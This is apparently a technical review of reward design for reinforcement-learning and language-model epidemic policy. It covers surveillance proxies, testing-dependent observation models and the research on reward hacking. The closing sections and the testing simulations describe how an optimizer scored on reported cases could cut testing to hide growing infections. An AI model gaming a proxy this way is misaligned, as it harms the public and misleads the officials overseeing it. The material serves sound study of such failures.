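Until February 2022, the CDC rated each community's risk by new cases per 100,000 people and test positivity, both over seven days (Schweich, 2022, *COVID-19*). On 25 February it introduced COVID-19 Community Levels, which rely mainly on hospital figures. Wisconsin's health department (DHS) justified the new approach by citing wide access to vaccines, tests and treatment and high immunity in the population. A smaller share of infections now led to hospitalization, so the same number of cases meant less serious illness than before.

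Under the CDC rule, an official first checks whether the area had at least 200 new cases per 100,000 people in the past week, which determines the scale to use. The official then uses that scale to rate new COVID-19 hospital admissions and the share of staffed hospital beds that COVID-19 patients occupy. The higher of the two ratings becomes the area's level, which is low, medium or high.

CDC's *Scientific Rationale summary COVID 19 Community Levels* (2022) lists measures the agency considered and rejected, including intensive-care beds, test positivity and percentage changes in cases or admissions. The agency kept new cases as a possible leading indicator. CHEAC's *CDC Unveils COVID-19 Community Levels*, a notice from California's county health executives, describes the remaining role of new cases as an early warning.

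According to HHS's *Indicators for Monitoring COVID-19 Community Levels and Making Public Health Recommendations* (2022), hospital admissions reflect the amount of severe disease and occupied beds reflect the remaining capacity. The occupied-bed figure includes infected patients who came in for another reason. Counting them makes sense for measuring capacity, because they still need isolation, but an optimizer that treated them all as severely ill with COVID-19 would overestimate severe disease.

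The new rule made testing less important but still left an incentive to test less. An area with 12 weekly admissions per 100,000 people, 5% of its beds occupied by COVID-19 patients, and 210 cases per 100,000 would be rated high, the level at which the CDC recommended masks indoors. If a test site closed and the reported rate dropped to 190, the level would become medium even though just as many people were in hospital. An optimizer could use case counts for early warning more safely if it observed them but was rewarded only on hospital or survey figures.

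Relying on hospital admissions also means reacting later. *Use of Wastewater Metrics to Track COVID-19 in the US* shifted admissions by two weeks when comparing them with virus levels in sewage. If infections double every week, they quadruple in two weeks. The CDC's levels were advice to communities, and nobody trained a system to lower them, so we can't judge from their record how well they would work as a reward.

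### Rewarding the simulator's true infections and deaths

Many RL studies avoid the measurement problem because their simulator knows who is infected. Khadilkar, Ganu and Seetharam (2020), in *Optimising Lockdown Policies for Epidemic Control using Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 640 Indian districts and trained a system to decide each week which of them to lock down. Alongside a smaller weekly score, each district received this reward at the end of the year:

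reward = 2 − (250,000 × deaths / population + 100,000 × infections / population + days of lockdown / 364)

In an average district of two million people, one infection lowers the reward as much as 18 days of lockdown, and one death as much as 45 days. Infections still make up 96% of the health penalty, because only about 1.6% of infected people die in this simulator. For every 1,000 infections, the reward falls by 50 points for the infections and 2 points for the 16 deaths that follow. A treatment that halved the death rate would therefore barely change the reward.

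The learned policy locked down many districts early and reopened them slowly. It led to fewer infections, deaths and lockdowns than rules such as closing a district whenever more than four people per million had symptoms.

The system received the exact share of people with symptoms in every district, which no government has. To compare their model with India's reported cases, Khadilkar and colleagues assumed that the count included 75% of infections with symptoms and 25% of those without. Even so, reported growth slowed less after the national lockdown than most models predicted. One possible explanation they offered was that testing was still catching up. If that is right, a system scored on reported cases would have underestimated the lockdown's effect.

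Arango and Pelov (2020), in *COVID-19 Pandemic Cyclic Lockdown Optimization Using Reinforcement Learning*, based the reward on intensive-care bed use instead of infections. Their system switched a simulated region of 20 million people between open and locked down. It lost 0.1 points for each day of lockdown, and when bed use was more than 5% above a set limit, it lost points in proportion to the excess.

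The researchers first tried a reward based only on the gap between bed use and the limit, but the resulting policy was sometimes good and sometimes very poor. Adding a separate lockdown penalty addressed this. They then tuned the weight on bed use by hand over repeated runs. How to weigh overloaded hospitals against closed businesses is a political judgement, but the researchers chose the weighting to make training stable.

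### Noisy observations with a true reward

Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies*, put their system in a position closer to a real government's. They simulated a town with 10 hospital places and 1,000 people, who moved between homes, schools, shops and offices. Each day the system could raise, lower or maintain restrictions, from stage 0 (none) to stage 4, which closed schools, offices and non-essential shops.

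The system saw test results and the number of people in hospital. Each day the town tested 2% of people without symptoms and 30% of those with symptoms, and some results were wrong. The visible epidemic was therefore smaller and later than the real one. But the reward used the true number of people in critical condition:

reward = −0.4 × max((n − C) / C, 0) − 0.1 × (stage / 4)^1.5

Here n is the number of people in critical condition and C is the number of hospital places. A further penalty of 0.02 for each stage of change discouraged constant switching.

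With 15 people in critical condition at stage 2, the hospital term is −0.2 and the restriction term is about −0.035. A day at stage 4 lowers the reward by 0.1, the same as exceeding hospital capacity by a quarter. The hospital term is zero until capacity runs out, so the reward is the same with ten critical patients as with none. The formula also leaves out deaths, so preventing one does not directly raise the reward while the hospital has room.

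Kompella and colleagues trained the system for about a million steps in simulated 120-day epidemics and compared it with several fixed rules. The best fixed rule went to stage 4 once ten people were infected, stayed there for 30 days and then relaxed by one stage every 10 days. Over 30 simulated epidemics, the learned policy beat this rule on every measure compared. It also worked well in a town of 10,000.

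This is good evidence that a system can learn to act on incomplete test results, at least while testing stays the same. But the system had better information than a government would. During training, the part that estimates the value of each action received the true number of infections. The simulator also assumes that everyone who becomes critically ill or dies has tested positive, so the cases that affect the reward most are always counted.

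### Rewarding reported figures

Other systems calculated their reward from official reports. Kwak, Ling and Hui (2021), in *Deep reinforcement learning approaches for global public health strategies for COVID-19 pandemic*, used data from 216 countries and territories up to November 2020. Their reward penalized accelerating infections and deaths and favoured accelerating recoveries, in the ratio 2:1:1. They gave infections the most weight partly because deaths and recoveries come too late to guide a quick response.

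Kwak and colleagues acknowledge that expanding testing can by itself raise the case count. If a country closed its borders and then opened more test sites, the data could therefore mislead the system about the effect of closing borders. Reported recoveries do not correct this, because they include only people who tested positive. The system mostly recommended imposing restrictions earlier than governments had, which other research also supports, but its reward did not account for the economic or social harm of restrictions.

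Mannarini, Posa and colleagues (2022), in *What If…?*, rewarded an RL system for lowering both unemployment and the effective reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. They trained one neural network to predict R from the policies of 116 countries and another to predict unemployment in 29 European countries. The RL system then chose weekly levels for nine policies, including school closures and travel controls. Its reward gave equal weight to the percentage reductions in predicted R and predicted unemployment.

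Because the reward is based on percentage changes, lowering unemployment from 5% to 4% earns 20 points before weighting, twice as much as lowering R from 1.0 to 0.9. Because R describes growth, a given reduction in R earns the same reward whether ten people are infected or ten thousand.

The researchers estimated R from reported cases, so a change in the share of infections that are reported distorts the estimate. Suppose the number of new infections is constant and people infect others about five days after catching the virus. If the share reported falls by 10% a week, the estimated R is about 0.93 instead of 1. The estimate returns to 1 when the share stops falling, so an optimizer would have to keep lowering it to keep its reward.

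Mannarini and colleagues saw this danger and removed testing and contact tracing from the policies they assessed, because reducing either would artificially lower R. This sensible precaution prevents the system from recommending less testing, but the data still reflect past changes in testing. If countries tended to close workplaces while laboratories were overloaded, the network may attribute to the closures a fall in R that came from missed cases.

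The study aims to predict the reported figures that policymakers routinely use, and explicitly makes no claim about how its measures relate to what really happened. Its main result is that the recommended policies would lower R by 0.25, against 0.025 for the policies governments chose, while raising unemployment much less. The same networks scored the recommendations during training and produced this estimate, so any error in them that the system learned to exploit would also make the result look better.

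The technology company Cognizant took a similar approach in 2020. It trained a neural network on confirmed cases and records of government restrictions, then searched for policies with few predicted cases and low cost. Cognizant and the XPRIZE foundation also held a competition with the same two goals. Unlike Mannarini and colleagues, the organizers let entrants set testing policy. Reducing testing could therefore improve an entry's score if the model used to judge entries predicted fewer confirmed cases as a result.

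### What changes when nobody knows the true number

The results from Khadilkar, Arango and Kompella show that RL can find good policies when the reward is measured reliably. In a real town, nobody knows the true number of infections. A trained system doesn't need a reward to make recommendations, but its owners need some score to judge whether it works and to train it further. If they use reported data for that score, they change the objective from reducing actual infections to reducing reported ones.

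Suppose 14 people in the town are in critical condition but the hospital has only 10 places. Kompella's formula gives a hospital penalty of 0.16 if it uses the true number of critical patients. If the owners use occupied beds instead, they count 10 patients and the penalty is zero, because the other four never got a bed. The penalty stays at zero however bad the epidemic gets, unless the hospital adds beds beyond its official capacity, so the system would earn the most reward by ending all restrictions.

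A policy can also fail after training even if its reward stays the same. Kompella's system learned from a simulated town where daily testing rates never changed. If a real town halved its testing, the same epidemic would look smaller, and the system might relax restrictions too early. None of these three studies let the system change the amount of testing, so they could not have shown it learning to hide infections. Experiments that deliberately reward the wrong quantity are better suited to finding that behaviour.

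Retraining on real outcomes is too slow to correct such errors. *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* (Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that learned only from the ongoing epidemic. It updated its estimates every ten days for 300 days, which gave it 30 updates to learn the value of 800 combinations of intensive-care occupancy and restrictions. It reacted too late, and average occupancy rose above England's actual peak.

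Their better method refits a simulator to the latest intensive-care figures every ten days and trains on many simulated epidemics before each decision, so it depends on those figures being right. Its reward uses reported occupancy, which in the simulator varies randomly around the true number. With 1,000 beds occupied, a typical error is about 300, but reports are as likely to be too high as too low. Real errors may all be in the same direction, for instance if hospitals run out of tests or leave beds out of their reports, and further training would not average them out.

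*Reward Engineering for Spatial Epidemic Simulations* (Rakhshandehroo and Coombs, 2025) reports that earlier work had not systematically examined how the reward affects what epidemic systems learn. The study compared five rewards for one simulated person trying to avoid infection and found large differences in behaviour and survival. This supports testing several rewards before choosing one, but the study does not cover governments or reported data.

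### Fixed weights or a choice of trade-offs

Most of these rewards combine health and economic cost into one number. Iannucci and colleagues examined how much the weights matter, using a model of England from August 2020. Every ten days, their system chose between no restrictions, mild closures, a partial lockdown and a full lockdown. The daily reward was

reward = −(occupied intensive-care beds) − κ × (cost of restrictions)

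The penalty for a full lockdown is 800 times the number of consecutive days it has lasted, multiplied by a weight, κ. On the tenth day, this equals the penalty for 1,600 occupied beds when κ is 0.2, and for 6,400 when κ is 0.8. In the experiments, the system also received a penalty of one million whenever occupancy exceeded 5,000 beds.

With κ at 0.2, the system chose strict measures and reduced intensive-care use well below what England experienced. As κ increased, it avoided strict measures and accepted more patients in intensive care. The researchers consulted epidemiologists about the costs but describe the values as illustrative and leave the final choice to policymakers. Readers told only that the system beat the government's policy would not know that the size of its advantage depends on these values.

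The formula also assigns a lower cost to interrupted lockdowns than to continuous ones with the same number of lockdown days, because the lockdown cost grows with each consecutive day. At κ = 0.2, 20 days in a row cost 33,600 points, while two ten-day lockdowns separated by ten unrestricted days cost 17,600. Businesses might well prefer the single long closure.

Iannucci and colleagues compared two kinds of policy. One tightens restrictions as occupancy rises above each of three thresholds, so officials can read the rule and predict what it will recommend. The other uses Q-learning, a standard RL method that estimates the long-term value of each action. Their total rewards were close when κ was 0.2, but Q-learning did better at the higher values.

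The comparison may favour Q-learning because of how the study discounts future outcomes. Both methods use a discount factor of 0.95, but the threshold method applies it every day and Q-learning applies it every ten days. A patient who needs intensive care 20 days after a decision therefore counts for 36% of full weight under the threshold method and 90% under Q-learning. Q-learning's higher reward is thus weak evidence that officials should give up a threshold rule they can understand.

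Liu and colleagues criticize plain weighted sums because they can overlook good compromises. Suppose three policies have these results:

| Policy | Deaths | Weeks of closure |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 10 |
| Middle | 160 | 7 |
| Light | 200 | 2 |

The middle policy scores better than the strict one only if a week of closure counts for more than 20 deaths, and better than the light one only if a week counts for fewer than 8. No fixed weight satisfies both conditions, so an optimizer using a weighted sum will never choose the middle policy, even if officials would prefer it.

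Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the goals separate. It searches for Pareto-optimal policies, where no alternative does better on one goal without doing worse on another. All three policies in the table are Pareto-optimal, and officials can choose among them.

Chen and Zilka (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL*, trained one system to offer such choices for infections, deaths and economic cost. It set closures, vaccination and quarantine on scales from 0 to 10 over 50 simulated days. When balancing the goals, it used moderate measures throughout. When the goal was to suppress infections, it started with strict measures and eased them as cases fell. When the goal was to protect the economy, it used no interventions and infections rose.

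That last policy can't be Pareto-optimal, although the method is supposed to produce policies that are, because it includes no vaccination. The study counts only closures and quarantine towards economic cost, so vaccinating at full strength would have reduced infections without increasing the cost. Officials who trusted the menu of policies would have missed this better option. Chen and Zilka also say that they did not calibrate the economic cost to real data, so it can rank strategies roughly, but a finance ministry could not use it to estimate what they would cost.

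Separate goals do not correct a bad health measure. Chen and Zilka fitted their simulator to reported cases, which they treated as infections. In the town from the first section, the closure left 3,000 reported cases and reducing testing left 2,200. If the menu used reported cases and reducing testing were also cheaper, it would appear better on both goals. The closure would then be dropped from the menu, and officials would not see that option even though it leaves fewer infections.

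A menu also makes it easier for officials to justify a decision afterwards. A minister can pick the policy with the fewest closures and later say that the resulting balance between deaths and closures was always intended. If the weights are instead fixed and published in advance, anyone can check whether the system did what its owners asked. A designer who offers a menu can limit these later justifications by asking officials to choose before the system starts, and to record how many extra deaths or weeks of closure they would accept before changing their choice.

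## Modelling testing and reporting as things that policy changes

When officials use a simulator to choose between policies, it has to predict how each policy would affect both the spread of the disease and the number of reported cases. Many epidemic simulators can't do this. The one Kompella and colleagues built, for example, tested the same share of people every day. A system trained in that simulator wouldn't learn that 100 reported cases probably reflect more infections after half the test sites close.

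The observation model is the part of a simulator that turns infections into the tests, cases and admissions that officials see. If policy can change testing, the observation model needs the testing policy as an input. A simulator that treats reported cases as infections cannot represent a cut in testing. A model fitted to past case counts may predict that cutting tests prevents disease, because reported cases fell wherever testing did.

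### Building the simulator

The simplest version has one hidden quantity, the number of new infections in week t, written I(t). A transition rule gives next week's infections, and an observation rule gives this week's reported cases, C(t):

I(t + 1) = I(t) × [a × 2/3 + (1 − a) × 4/3]

C(t) = a × I(t)

The testing policy sets the ascertainment rate, a. Suppose high testing finds 50% of infections and low testing finds 20%. Undiagnosed people infect 4/3 others on average, and diagnosed people infect half as many because some of them isolate. Under high testing the bracket equals 1, so infections hold steady. Under low testing it equals 1.2, so they grow by 20% a week.

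The testing policy has to appear in the transition rule, so that the simulator includes the harm done by cutting testing, and in the observation rule, so that it includes the false fall in reported cases that follows.

More detailed models work with a daily chance of diagnosis. Zhou and Ji (2020), in *Semiparametric Bayesian Inference for the Transmission Dynamics of COVID-19*, divide infectious people into those with a diagnosis and those without. Each day a share α of the undiagnosed recover or die, and testing finds a share γ of the rest. The ascertainment rate is then

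a = γ(1 − α) / [α + γ(1 − α)]

If α is 10%, testing has to find about 11% of the remaining undiagnosed people each day to reach an ascertainment rate of 50%, and 2.8% to reach 20%. *What you saw is what you got?* (2024) uses similar reasoning in a model that corrects case counts for testing intensity. It shows that the ascertainment rate doesn't depend on assumptions about how people catch the disease, so a designer can revise those assumptions without changing the observation rule.

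A cut in testing lowers every reported case count, so adding random error to the counts is not enough to model it. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds uncertainty to both the measured number of infected people and the timing of interventions, which prepares a system for noisy data but not for this bias. *Markovian And Non-Markovian Processes with Active Decision Making Strategies* (2020) comes closer by modelling a hidden epidemic of which officials see only a fraction, but its actions are levels of lockdown and don't include changing the amount of testing.

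### High and low testing over ten weeks

The table follows the two testing policies from a starting point of 1,000 infections a week.

| Through week | Reported cases, high testing | Reported cases, low testing | Infections, high testing | Infections, low testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 728 | 3,000 | 3,640 |
| 6 | 3,000 | 1,986 | 6,000 | 9,930 |
| 9 | 4,500 | 4,160 | 9,000 | 20,799 |
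| 10 | 5,000 | 5,192 | 10,000 | 25,959 |

Over six weeks, low testing leads to a third fewer reported cases but about 3,930 more infections. Total reported cases are lower with low testing through week nine and higher from week ten. If infections under low testing grew by only 10% a week, this reversal would not happen until week 18.

A longer scoring period helps less if the system can change testing every week. The ten-week plan with the fewest reported cases uses high testing for four weeks, then low testing for six. It leads to 3,986 reported cases, fewer than under either constant policy, and about 13,900 infections. However long the scoring period is, the plan with the fewest reported cases ends with six weeks of low testing, because most of the resulting growth comes after scoring stops.

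Many systems plan a fixed number of weeks ahead, act for one week and then plan again. In this example, a system that planned six weeks ahead would always choose low testing, while one that planned seven weeks ahead would always choose high testing. If the system could also stop testing altogether, it would do so however far ahead it planned, and it would report zero cases indefinitely while infections grew by a third each week.

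Discounting has much the same effect as a short horizon. With a discount factor of 0.95 per day, each week counts about 70% as much as the one before. Even if the simulation ran forever and infections never stopped growing, low testing would have the lower discounted total, at 1,235 reported cases against 1,657 with high testing. With a factor of 0.99, high testing would have the lower total in the long run.

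Reporting delays make low testing look better for longer. If each case takes two weeks to enter the count, high testing doesn't look better until week 12, when the totals cover only ten weeks of infections. An official watching weekly figures would also get a late warning. Under low testing, weekly reports first exceed the old level of 500 in week nine, when there are already 4,300 infections a week instead of 1,000.

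Scoring on deaths favours high testing, but only slightly if scoring stops after six weeks. With four weeks between infection and death, only infections from the first two weeks have led to deaths by then. At the English fatality ratio of 0.67%, that means about 13 deaths under high testing and 15 under low testing, a difference smaller than chance variation. If the simulator runs for another four weeks to count the remaining deaths among people infected in the first six, the totals are 40 under high testing and 67 under low testing.

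The designer can instead score the system on estimated infections, calculated by dividing reported cases by the ascertainment rate under the current testing policy. This gives 6,000 infections for high testing and 9,930 for low testing, and ranks the two policies correctly from the second week. If the model still used a 50% rate after testing was cut, it would estimate only 3,972 infections, and the system would choose low testing. The rate doesn't have to be exact, because over six weeks high testing scores better as long as the model's rate for low testing is below 33%.

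Rewarding a system for finding cases is no safer. *A Partially Observable MDP Approach for Sequential Testing for Infectious Diseases* (2020) warns that a reward for detecting as many infections as possible encourages policies that let people become infected so that they can be detected later. In the paper's example, this reward would favour high testing for nine weeks, then low testing from week ten, when there are many more infections to find.

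### Estimating infections that nobody saw

In a real epidemic, analysts have to estimate both the hidden infections and the ascertainment rate. They usually simulate many possible epidemics, calculate the cases and deaths each would have produced, and keep those that resemble the official record. The simulations they keep give a range of plausible histories.

Le, Raynal and colleagues (2022), in *Framework for assessing and easing global COVID-19 travel restrictions*, did this for 92 countries using approximate Bayesian computation, which is useful when a model is too complex for analysts to calculate directly how probable the data are. They began each country's record only after the country had passed 500 confirmed cases, because estimates of undetected infections were unstable before that.

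Zhou and Ji fitted their model to daily confirmed cases from six US states. Their software lets an analyst make the diagnosis rate depend on the number of tests, but they found that effect hard to detect and assumed a constant average rate in their own analysis. That assumption may be acceptable for describing a past epidemic, but it is a serious gap when an optimizer will control testing, because its simulator must accurately predict how testing affects diagnosis.

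Deaths provide a second source of information. *Inferring True COVID19 Infection Rates From Deaths* divides deaths by the infection fatality ratio and shifts the result back by the average time to death. It considers fatality ratios of 0.66% and 1.3%, which imply about 150 and 77 infections per death, respectively. The estimate also depends on the assumed delay. This paper cites an average of 17.8 days, but Irons and Raftery (2021), in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 infections from deaths, confirmed cases, tests, and random surveys*, use 23. If infections are doubling every week, the longer delay makes the estimate for any given day about two-thirds higher.

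Irons and Raftery combined the two sources. They first fitted an epidemic model to deaths in Indiana and Ohio, using random surveys to pin down the fatality ratio. They then compared the estimated infections with confirmed cases and found that the share detected rose roughly with the square root of testing:

share of all infections detected so far = φ × √(tests so far / population)

Here φ is a constant they estimated from the data. Under this rule, a state has to quadruple its cumulative tests to double the share detected. They applied the rule to the other states, most of which had no such survey. In Indiana, the estimated number of infections per confirmed case fell from 14.7 on 1 May 2020 to 2.3 by March 2021, counting from the start of the epidemic each time.

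This observation rule depends on testing, but a designer shouldn't copy it into a simulator unchanged. Irons and Raftery built it for a year in which states were expanding testing, and it uses cumulative tests, which can never fall. If a state stopped testing, the formula would still predict that the state was finding the same share of new infections. A simulator for an optimizer needs a rule based on current testing, with data from places that cut testing as well as places that expanded it.

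### Different epidemics with the same counts

Reported cases can fall while an epidemic grows, because they depend on both the number of infections and the ascertainment rate, the share of infections that are reported. If infections grow by 20% a week while the ascertainment rate falls by 20% a week, reported cases fall by 4% a week, since 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. It is therefore difficult to tell whether a change in case counts comes from infections or ascertainment, which statisticians call an identifiability problem.

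The problem also arises with diseases other than COVID-19. *A modeling approach for estimating dynamic measles case detection rates* (2022) notes that reported measles cases can rise because of more infections, more people seeking care, or both, and that analysts need extra information to tell these causes apart.

Even a constant ascertainment rate cannot be estimated from early case counts. *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* (2020) shows why. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially, and any fixed share of them grows at the same rate, so the growth rate can't be used to estimate the share. Later the epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect, and the timing of the slowdown can be used to estimate how many have been infected. If a city of one million has reported 100,000 cases, half the population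 has been infected at an ascertainment rate of 20%, but only a fifth at 50%.

Closures and cautious behaviour also slow an epidemic, so analysts can mistake their effect for that of immunity. The size of the population at risk may also be uncertain. *A linear noise approximation for stochastic epidemic models* (2020) finds that the data only weakly determine the hidden epidemic when analysts have to estimate both that size and the chance of detecting a case.

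Estimates of how many US infections went unreported vary widely. For the spring of 2020, *Estimating the cumulative incidence of COVID-19 in the United States* puts the ascertainment rate at 11.2%, with a range of 6.4% to 40.5%. Estimates still differed after more data became available. Irons and Raftery estimated about 50 million infections by the end of 2020, the CDC estimated 83 million, and *Reconstructing the course of the COVID-19 epidemic over 2020* estimated that 28% of the population had been infected, or roughly 92 million people.

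These differences affect what an optimizer learns. If one simulator starts 2021 with 28% of people already infected and immune, and another starts with 50 million infections, each infected person in the first infects about 15% fewer others, all else being equal, so reopening will look safer there. A designer should therefore train and test a policy in several simulators that all fit the record, and be suspicious of any policy that does well in only one.

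Additional data, such as random surveys before and after a change in testing, narrow the range of estimates more reliably than a better method of fitting the model. An agency can also expand testing in randomly chosen districts and compare their case counts with those of the other districts. Most of the early difference will come from detection, because the extra diagnoses will not yet have had time to slow transmission.

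### The world-models framework

Memon, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Toward World Models for Epidemiology*, proposed in April 2026 to build epidemic simulators around this separation. A world model is a learned simulator that predicts how an environment responds to actions. Their version has a hidden state, x, which includes true infections, immunity, contacts, public behaviour and slower changes such as new variants. With u for the action and o for what officials observe, its two main rules are

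x(t + 1) ~ P(x(t + 1) | x(t), u(t))

o(t) ~ Ω(o(t) | x(t), u(t − 1))

The symbol ~ means that the model draws each value at random from the probabilities on the right. The first rule is the transition rule, and the second is the observation rule. Observations depend on the latest action as well as on the epidemic, so a change in testing policy can alter the case count by itself. The framework lets designers score a policy on the hidden state, and so reward fewer infections instead of fewer reports. One of the paper's formulas for training the model leaves the action out of the observation rule. A designer who copied it literally would lose the link between testing policy and case counts.

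The paper's first case study is about people misreporting their own behaviour. It cites a Kenyan study in which 12% of people said they did not wear masks, but observers found that almost 90% did not. Memon and colleagues simulated three epidemics that started with the same transmission and in which an authority relied on such reports. One had no misreporting, one had some, and one had misreporting throughout. The more people misreported, the longer it took to bring the reproduction number below one, because the authority overestimated compliance and acted too weakly or too late.

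This supports the argument that biased observations can worsen an epidemic by misleading the people who respond to it. The researchers describe their case studies as deliberately minimal, so the simulation doesn't show how large the effect would be in a real country. The simulation is also about masks and vaccination rather than hidden cases, though an authority that sees too few cases could make the same mistake.

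Another case study estimates infections from hospitalizations using a fixed ratio. Memon and colleagues support this ratio by citing American antibody data from September 2021 to February 2022. Omicron replaced Delta during those months, and a much smaller share of infections led to hospital admission. A simulator that kept using the autumn ratio would have badly underestimated infections that winter, even though its hidden state was meant to prevent this kind of error.

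### Language models that recommend policy

Large language models can also choose epidemic policy. Unlike most RL systems, they can read guidance and give reasons for a decision. In *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026) had GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, play the mayor of a city of one million people. Each week it received the latest case count and a few past decisions, then set business restrictions between 0% and 100%.

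The model mostly reacted to the previous week's cases. Adding a paragraph about how epidemics grow and how restrictions slow them led it to act earlier and cut infections over the year by about a third. Without that paragraph, averaging ten answers made the results worse.

The simulated mayor saw every infection, without delay or error. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan acknowledge that real officials don't have such data. The model responds strongly to recent cases, so a drop in testing would probably lead it to loosen restrictions. The study didn't test whether giving the model another paragraph, explaining that fewer tests produce fewer reported cases, would prevent this.

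*Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (2026) gives each region its own language model and lets the models exchange information so they can account for travel between regions. Sharing reports helps only if they are comparable across regions, because a region that tests little could look safe to its neighbours.

Memon and colleagues tested language models on data from all 50 US states. Their world model was itself a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, which they fine-tuned on COVID-19 records from January 2021 to late 2022. It predicted each state's hospitalization trend for the following week in one of five categories, much like PandemicLLM, an earlier forecasting system that *Human Mobility in Epidemic Modeling* (2025) describes. The tested models set levels for 13 kinds of policy over six weeks, starting on 5 September 2022.

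| Who chose the policies | Match with historical policies | Fall in hospitalizations |
|---|---|---|
| State governments (historical) | – | 37.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.8% | 46.5% |
| Qwen-7B | 30.3% | 39.1% |
| Qwen-7B, with instructions rewritten after simulated results | 49.5% | 48.7% |
| Qwen-7B, after reinforcement learning | 42.2% | 46.1% |

In the world model, GPT-4o-mini's policies led to about 15% fewer hospitalizations at the end of the six weeks than the historical policies did. This shows that a language model can propose detailed policies that score better in a learned simulator than those of real governments. Both language models were small and are now outdated, so newer ones might do better on the same test.

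The paper doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini would have kept anyone out of hospital. The world model was trained on data from states that chose their own measures, often in response to rising admissions, so its estimates of their effects may be wrong. The paper also leaves unclear whether the 37.1% fall is recorded or simulated. If it is recorded, some of the gap could be the world model's forecasting error.

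The score counted only hospitalizations and ignored the downsides of restrictions, so GPT-4o-mini could have beaten the state governments simply by choosing stricter measures. The experiment also left out the most relevant part of the framework, because its world model predicts hospitalization trends directly, without separately estimating infections or specifying how testing changes the count. The results don't show whether a language model scored on reported cases would cut testing.

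A follow-up in October addressed one of these weaknesses. Memon, Su and colleagues (2026), in *EpiWorld*, gave a language model fixed public-health rules, standard epidemiological tools and a store of lessons from earlier simulations. On US data from the Omicron wave, their world model predicted 59.3% fewer hospitalizations over eight weeks under the system's policies than under historical ones. The researchers also tested the system on simulated epidemics, since a policy might score well because of quirks in the world model. There the system reduced hospitalizations by 22.0% according to the world model and by 25.5% in the separate simulator that had produced the training data. The six methods they compared ranked in the same order in both.

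That is good evidence that the ranking didn't depend on errors in the learned model. But in the second simulator, the system could choose only the overall strictness of restrictions, on a five-step scale. Testing policy was one of the 13 actions in the US data, and nobody can rerun the American Omicron wave with different policies. The check therefore provides no evidence about whether the world model correctly predicts the effects of testing.

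One of the system's tools estimates expected deaths, starting from an ascertainment rate of 30%. That figure can be adjusted using lessons from earlier simulations. If the system also sets testing policy, the figure has to change whenever the system changes the number of tests.

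## Testing whether the optimizer exploits its reward

If a simulator tracks infections and reported cases separately, a designer can train a system to reduce reported cases and then grade it on infections. If reported cases fall while infections rise, the designer has found the problem before the system is used in a real town. Researchers have run similar tests in a COVID-19 simulator, though they built a different flaw into the reward.

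### Two definitions of reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy while doing badly on the true outcome. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define it as a property of two reward functions. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

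J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In the town with 10,000 infections a week, let π be the closure and π′ the testing cut. With the negative of reported cases as the proxy reward, the closure scores −3,000 and the testing cut −2,200. With the negative of infections as the true reward, the closure scores −7,500 and the testing cut −11,000. The proxy ranks the testing cut higher, while the true reward ranks the closure higher, so this pair of rewards is hackable even if no system ever finds the testing cut.

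Skalse and colleagues proved that if a system may choose any policy, including ones that act partly at random, almost every proxy is hackable. The only exceptions are proxies that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, and cases where one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Total reward is a weighted sum of how often each action occurs in each situation, so unless the two sets of weights agree, some small shift in behaviour raises one reward and lowers the other.

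Designers can get a useful, unhackable proxy by limiting the menu of policies. If the system can't affect testing and 40% of infections are always reported, the reported case count ranks every closure policy correctly by infections. Adding the testing cut to the menu makes the same reward hackable.

Leaving things out of a reward is sometimes harmless. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house whose owner values three rooms equally. A reward that covers two of the rooms is safe, but one that covers only the attic is unsafe because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. In this example, omissions are safe if together they matter no more than any single thing the reward includes. The town's case count leaves out 6,000 of 10,000 infections, more than it includes.

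*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a less strict definition that depends on a base policy, such as an agency's current practice. A reward is a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

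If the base policy is to do nothing, the testing cut is reward hacking by this definition because it raises infections from 10,000 to 11,000. Combining the closure with the testing cut is not reward hacking, because it leaves 8,250 infections, fewer than doing nothing would, even though the closure alone would have left 7,500. An evaluator who applied only this definition would therefore approve a system that hides infections, as long as total infections stayed below the level under the base policy.

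### Leaving political cost out of the reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine flawed rewards in four settings, including the pandemic simulator that Kompella and colleagues built. Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of very different sizes on each flawed reward, then calculated the true reward each network earned.

In the pandemic setting, the true reward combined health, economic and political costs. For its version of the task, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) gives infections and political cost a weight of 10 each, the strictness of restrictions 0.1 and abrupt changes 0.01. The proxy reward leaves out political cost but is otherwise the same. The weights don't show how much each part contributes to the total, because the parts have different scales.

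When Pan and colleagues left out political cost, larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward, and the true reward dropped sharply beyond a certain network size. They call this sudden change a phase transition. Someone who had tested only small networks would have had little warning of the drop. When they kept all three costs but gave health too little weight, the true reward did not fall.

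The two pandemic results might suggest that a wrong weight is safer than a missing goal, and the other settings give this some support. Across all four settings, one of the four rewards with wrong weights lowered the true reward, compared with three of the four that replaced or left out a goal. The ninth flawed reward, which measured traffic speed only near a highway merge, also failed. Pan and colleagues call this a scope error because the proxy covers only part of what matters, which is also true of a case count.

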